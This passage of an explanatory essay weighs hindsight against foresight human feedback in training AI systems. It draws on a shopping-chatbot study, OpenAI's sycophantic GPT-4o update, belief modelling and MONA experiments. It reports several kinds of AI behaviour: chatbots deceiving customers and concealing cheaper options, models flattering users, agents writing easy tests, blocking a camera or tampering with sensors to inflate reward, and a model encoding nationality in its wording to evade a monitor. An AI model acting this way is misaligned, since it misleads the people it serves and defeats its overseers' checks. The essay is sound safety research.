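| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | PPO | 0.49 | 0.12 |

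When the chatbot learned from first impressions, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, so training itself produced a surrogate paradox. By the end of training, customers would have done better to ignore the chatbot and buy nothing. Learning from hindsight made utility positive, but at 0.18 it was far from the maximum of 1. Even the chatbot's own model, which was less accurate, could simulate outcomes well enough to be useful.

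In one conversation, a chatbot trained on first impressions recommended a $1,010 television for its 8K resolution, although its product data didn't specify the resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight correctly recommended the $1,438 set. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Some of the honesty also carried over to other tasks. When Llama-3-8B was trained only on shopping, its average accuracy on a set of tests for false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight but fell to 0.43 with first impressions.

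### Real people, real ratings

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on first impressions | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
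|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' early ratings differed by just 0.05, which gave almost no indication of which was better, while their later ratings differed by 1.06. Participants' early ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the second chatbot but not for the first. This is good evidence that outcomes can reflect people's interests better than first impressions, and that a chatbot can learn to exploit the difference.

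The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. People in the same scenario were therefore partly rating the same text, which makes the effective sample smaller than 200. However, Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios. The participants were also shopping to meet a requirement that the researchers had given them, so they had nothing of their own at stake.

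A separate check compared the simulated customers with real ones in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The language model preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are encouraging, but they would still happen about one time in 20 if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

### What simulated outcomes leave out

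The simulated outcome was mainly a check against a table of features. It could reveal that a television lacked 8K resolution, but not that the set would break after a year or that its owner would stop caring about resolution. A simulator can only show evaluators consequences it can predict. The experiments therefore support telling evaluators more about consequences, but they don't show how well people judge real outcomes months later.

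Liang and colleagues argue that even if a simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the simulator's predictions, because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. But the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator overlooks noise and so overrates a loud dishwasher, for example, the chatbot can earn more reward by steering customers towards it. The definition of utility also assumes that people's preferences are fixed, so it excludes a chatbot that changes what customers want. Changing their preferences would make the learning process riggable.

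Partial hindsight also has a gap, because people who learn only how their own choice turned out can't penalise a chatbot for hiding a better option. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and got what they needed, so the outcome gave them no reason to complain, even though they had paid $180 too much, for a utility of 0.81.

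### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

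In its first, blunter explanation, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). The fixes planned in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changes to training and instructions to explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy.

This looks like the shopping experiment on a much larger scale, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an early assessment, and published no comparison of versions with and without the ratings.

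The episode also shows that early feedback can be reliable. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial which suggested that users liked it. Both signals came before the outcome was known, and the testers' judgement was the better guide. One foresight signal can be much more reliable than another, depending on who gives it and what they are looking for.

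OpenAI recognised the problem two days after completing the rollout and finished reversing it about two days later. This is a short delay for outcome feedback, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a few days exposed many people to the fault.

Some outcomes need much longer. Liang and colleagues calculate how far hindsight over a limited period can misjudge the difference between two policies. If evaluators see N steps beyond the interaction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most

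γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, no policy's total return can exceed 10. Feedback given after 20 steps of hindsight can have an error of up to 1.1, and after 50 steps, up to 0.05. If each step in a chatbot's task is a day, feedback that accurate takes about seven weeks. A higher γ makes the wait longer. Liang and colleagues propose simulation to avoid this delay, but it replaces the actual outcome with a prediction.

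### Interpreting an early rating correctly

Designers who can't wait for the outcome may still learn from a mistaken rating if they know what the person believed when giving it. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera. People watching the video sometimes rewarded it because it appeared to be holding the ball. They misjudged the hand's position, but their ratings still correctly showed that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

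Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe behaviour by its features and assume that a person values it by adding up the value of each feature, weighted by how strongly it is present:

true return = sum of (actual strength × value)

feedback = sum of (believed strength × value).

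The values are the same in both lines, so a learner can infer them from the feedback and apply them to the actual features. Suppose customers care about 8K resolution and a low price. One customer believes a television has both and rates it 0.9. Another believes a different television has 8K resolution but a high price, and rates it 0.7. The resolution is then worth 0.7 and the low price 0.2. If the first television is cheap but lacks 8K resolution, its true return is 0.2, and the learner can calculate this before the customer who rated it 0.9 discovers the mistake.

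The method fails if people's beliefs don't vary enough. If every customer believes that their television has both features, the ratings are enough to establish only that the two values add up to 0.9. The resolution could be worth all of that or none of it. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people form across all their observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Prior knowledge about the values, such as that two features must matter equally, can also remove it.

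In practice, the designers would have to know which features people care about, what people believe about each case, and which features are actually present. The shop chatbot's designers at least have the product table, but there may be no equivalent for harder tasks, such as judging whether a long proof is correct. Lang and Forré acknowledge that exact models of belief are unrealistic. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical, so it is unclear whether a realistic belief model would have smaller errors than the ratings it is meant to correct.

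### Agents that game the outcome

The argument for waiting also assumes that outcomes are hard to manipulate. An agent that acts over many steps may be able to use its early actions to make its later ones look successful. In their work on MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

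MONA withholds later outcomes from the learner. At each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. This resembles the TD target, but a TD learner gradually corrects its forecast using later rewards, while a MONA agent isn't trained on how the rest of the task turns out.

The loan experiment described earlier was one of three. In another, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, all ten tests could be correct but use only isosceles triangles, so a program that always answers "yes" would pass them.

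The score for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, while the model's program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting credits the easy tests with 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 and the thorough ones with 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69. MONA credits both with 0.09, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

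Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned higher observed rewards than MONA, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA's programs did better. Farquhar and colleagues instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, and they acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent must push a box into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended return is just under 1. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from Farquhar and colleagues' released data. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes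 in 91.5% of episodes, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

These environments show that the problem can occur, but Farquhar and colleagues designed them to produce it. In a fourth environment, which they left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, but then returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. In one version of the loan experiment, a reversed sign accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The model still avoided mentioning nationality and encoded it in its wording, so it may not have learned to do this to escape the monitor.

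### Gaming the overseer in a single step

MONA doesn't stop an agent from misleading its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards but still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for its current action. For example, it could make a useless action sound promising. They say MONA can't solve sycophancy when a single flattering answer earns a high score. A shopping chatbot that lies to get a good rating at the end of a conversation has the same incentive if the whole conversation counts as one step.

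The two research groups mostly address different problems. Liang and colleagues try to stop an assistant from deceiving people about what will happen, while Farquhar and colleagues try to stop it from arranging outcomes so that it scores well. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback solves the first problem but risks creating the second. They would prefer to combine foresight with better tools for checking individual actions, and they think designers should make each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

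How much danger remains depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How the overseer would finish the task | Rewards only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be | Rewards only plans that the overseer can understand |
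| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from gaming |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| A simulation in which the agent finishes the task | Rewards any trick that works in the simulator |
| The real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

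Hindsight simulation seems closest to the fourth row, because a simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice and the result determines the feedback. In the loan experiment, the model exploited a similar setup by choosing a tone that changed a frozen copy's decision. A shopping chatbot could exploit the simulator in the same way if the simulator wrongly predicted the outcomes of some purchases.

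### What relying on approval costs

An agent that learns only from approval is limited by what its overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent can perform optimally if the approval for each action equals the value of taking it and acting optimally from then on. If approval instead equals the value of taking the action and then continuing as an expert would, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But an overseer who underestimates a good strategy will teach the agent to avoid it.

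Their example of such a strategy is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Suppose an overseer gives a surprising move a 30% chance of winning and a conventional one 50%, but the surprising move would actually win 70% of the time. A MONA agent chooses the conventional move, which lowers its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Outcome feedback would correct the mistake, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. But if the task had a faulty scoring system, the 70% could come from exploiting the fault, and the overseer's doubts would be useful. An overseer who doesn't understand the strategy can't tell these cases apart.

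Inaccurate approval causes a different problem. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of random noise to otherwise perfect approval in Camera Dropbox, an agent that looked only one step ahead no longer completed the task. Letting it plan a few more steps ahead restored good performance, but letting it plan too far ahead led it to block the camera. Even at high noise, some planning distance gave good performance without gaming, but a designer would have to find it.

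Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated the chances that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never gamed the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have needed more training. The absence of gaming is also hard to interpret, since an agent that rarely finishes the task may not have learned the trick either.

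Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in early 2025 but didn't recommend it for the systems of that time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most gaming, and advised more monitoring first. They proposed MONA for future agents whose strategies people can't evaluate, and for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable.

### Luck, blame and rare disasters

Outcomes also depend partly on luck, and people don't always allow for it. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to evaluate medical decisions and gambles after learning the results. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% risk of death. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, yet they tended to rate the same decision as better when it turned out well, a tendency known as outcome bias. Those who were asked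 said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

A reinforcement learner can tolerate this to some extent, because it doesn't need each decision to be rated fairly. If people rate every success 1 and every failure 0, an operation that succeeds 92% of the time averages 0.92, which is the right value for comparing it with alternatives. However, the learner needs about 1,600 outcomes for each option before the difference between a 92% and a 90% success rate is twice its standard error, whereas a person who already knows the two rates can choose immediately.

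But averaging removes the effect of luck only if people's ratings match the value of the outcomes. Suppose a repair succeeds 90% of the time and is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so it is worth 0.9 on average, while a safe alternative is always worth 0.8. If people blame the adviser for each failure and rate it −1.5 instead of 0, the repair's average rating is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. The learner will then choose the safe alternative however many ratings it collects, because outcome bias has made the error systematic rather than random.

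Rare disasters cause the opposite mistake. Suppose some investment advice beats the alternatives 999 times in 1,000 and ruins the client the other time. There is a 90% chance that the first 100 clients all do well. Their later ratings would be honest but misleading, whereas a financial expert who understood the risk could reject the advice in advance. Simulated hindsight could help if the designers showed evaluators many possible outcomes of one decision, including unlikely ones, but the simulator would have to model the risk.

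### Measured consequences as the reward

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that agents can't discover strategies beyond human understanding if their rewards come from people judging actions before the outcomes are known. They proposed basing rewards on measurements of the environment instead. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might earn rewards based on the person's heart rate and sleep. The user would also occasionally report how satisfied they were, and a second learning process would use these reports to adjust how much each measurement counted.

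This gives hindsight feedback two roles. Measured consequences train the agent continuously, and occasional human judgements correct the choice of measurements. If the agent improves the user's heart rate by making them miserable, the user's complaints should shift some weight to other measurements.

Steven Byrnes objects that this can't make a highly capable agent safe if every available combination of measurements is dangerous to maximise. An agent that cares only about fitness readings might do best by forcing the user to exercise or by tampering with the sensors. Penalising signs of distress gives it a reason to hide the user's distress. The user's answers can then only select among bad reward functions. They may also come too late, because an agent that is good at planning could anticipate the correction and prevent it. Camera Dropbox is a very simple example of an agent that improves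 a measurement by interfering with the sensor.

Byrnes's objection, like his essay on over-sculpting, is about future agents, not today's language models. He expects developers to be able to notice and fix most problems in current systems. His objection therefore challenges the assumption that user feedback will keep correcting fitness assistants as they become more capable, but it doesn't show that measured outcomes are a bad reward for today's assistants.

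Byrnes considers Farquhar and colleagues' MONA too restrictive and doesn't conclude that approval is the answer. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals. All of them expect outcome-trained agents to find strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton see this mainly as the benefit of learning from experience, whereas Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent it. Byrnes thinks this ability makes agents both useful and dangerous. He says nobody yet has a reward function that would make such agents safe, but he thinks one probably exists.

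### Which signal to trust first

Hindsight deserves more weight than foresight when several conditions hold together:

- The consequences that matter are visible to the evaluator, including what a better alternative would have achieved.
- The agent can't tamper with the outcome, its measurement or the choice of people who report it.
- There are enough outcomes for luck to average out, and people rate them by their value instead of by blame.
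- Any harm during the delay is small or reversible.

A shopping chatbot's claims about screen resolution meet most of these conditions. The customer can check the resolution at home, the chatbot can't change it, and the shop can refund the customer if the claim was wrong. The main gap is that the customer never hears about a cheaper product, which the shop could find by checking its own product table.

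Human feedback given before the outcome is known deserves more weight when the evaluator understands the action and its likely effects, can check the agent's claims about them, and has reason to think the agent could game the outcome. It is also the only useful human feedback for a mistake that nobody can undo. For example, a supervisor should reject a robot's plan to disable its camera before the robot carries it out, even if similar plans have led to high scores.

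Designers can also use outcomes to improve the judgment of the person who gives approval. For example, a loan officer who reviews an assistant's recommendations could study the outcomes of thousands of past loans that the assistant had no part in deciding. The officer's forecasts would become more accurate, and the assistant would gain nothing by manipulating old records. If the officer later retrained on loans that the assistant had recommended, the assistant's influence on outcomes would again affect the approval it receives.

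Favoring either the earlier or the later feedback is unsafe if the agent can both deceive evaluators before the outcome is known and manipulate the outcome they see later. As with other corrupted rewards, the designers then need a source of feedback that the agent can't influence. If they can't find one, they should limit what the agent is allowed to do.
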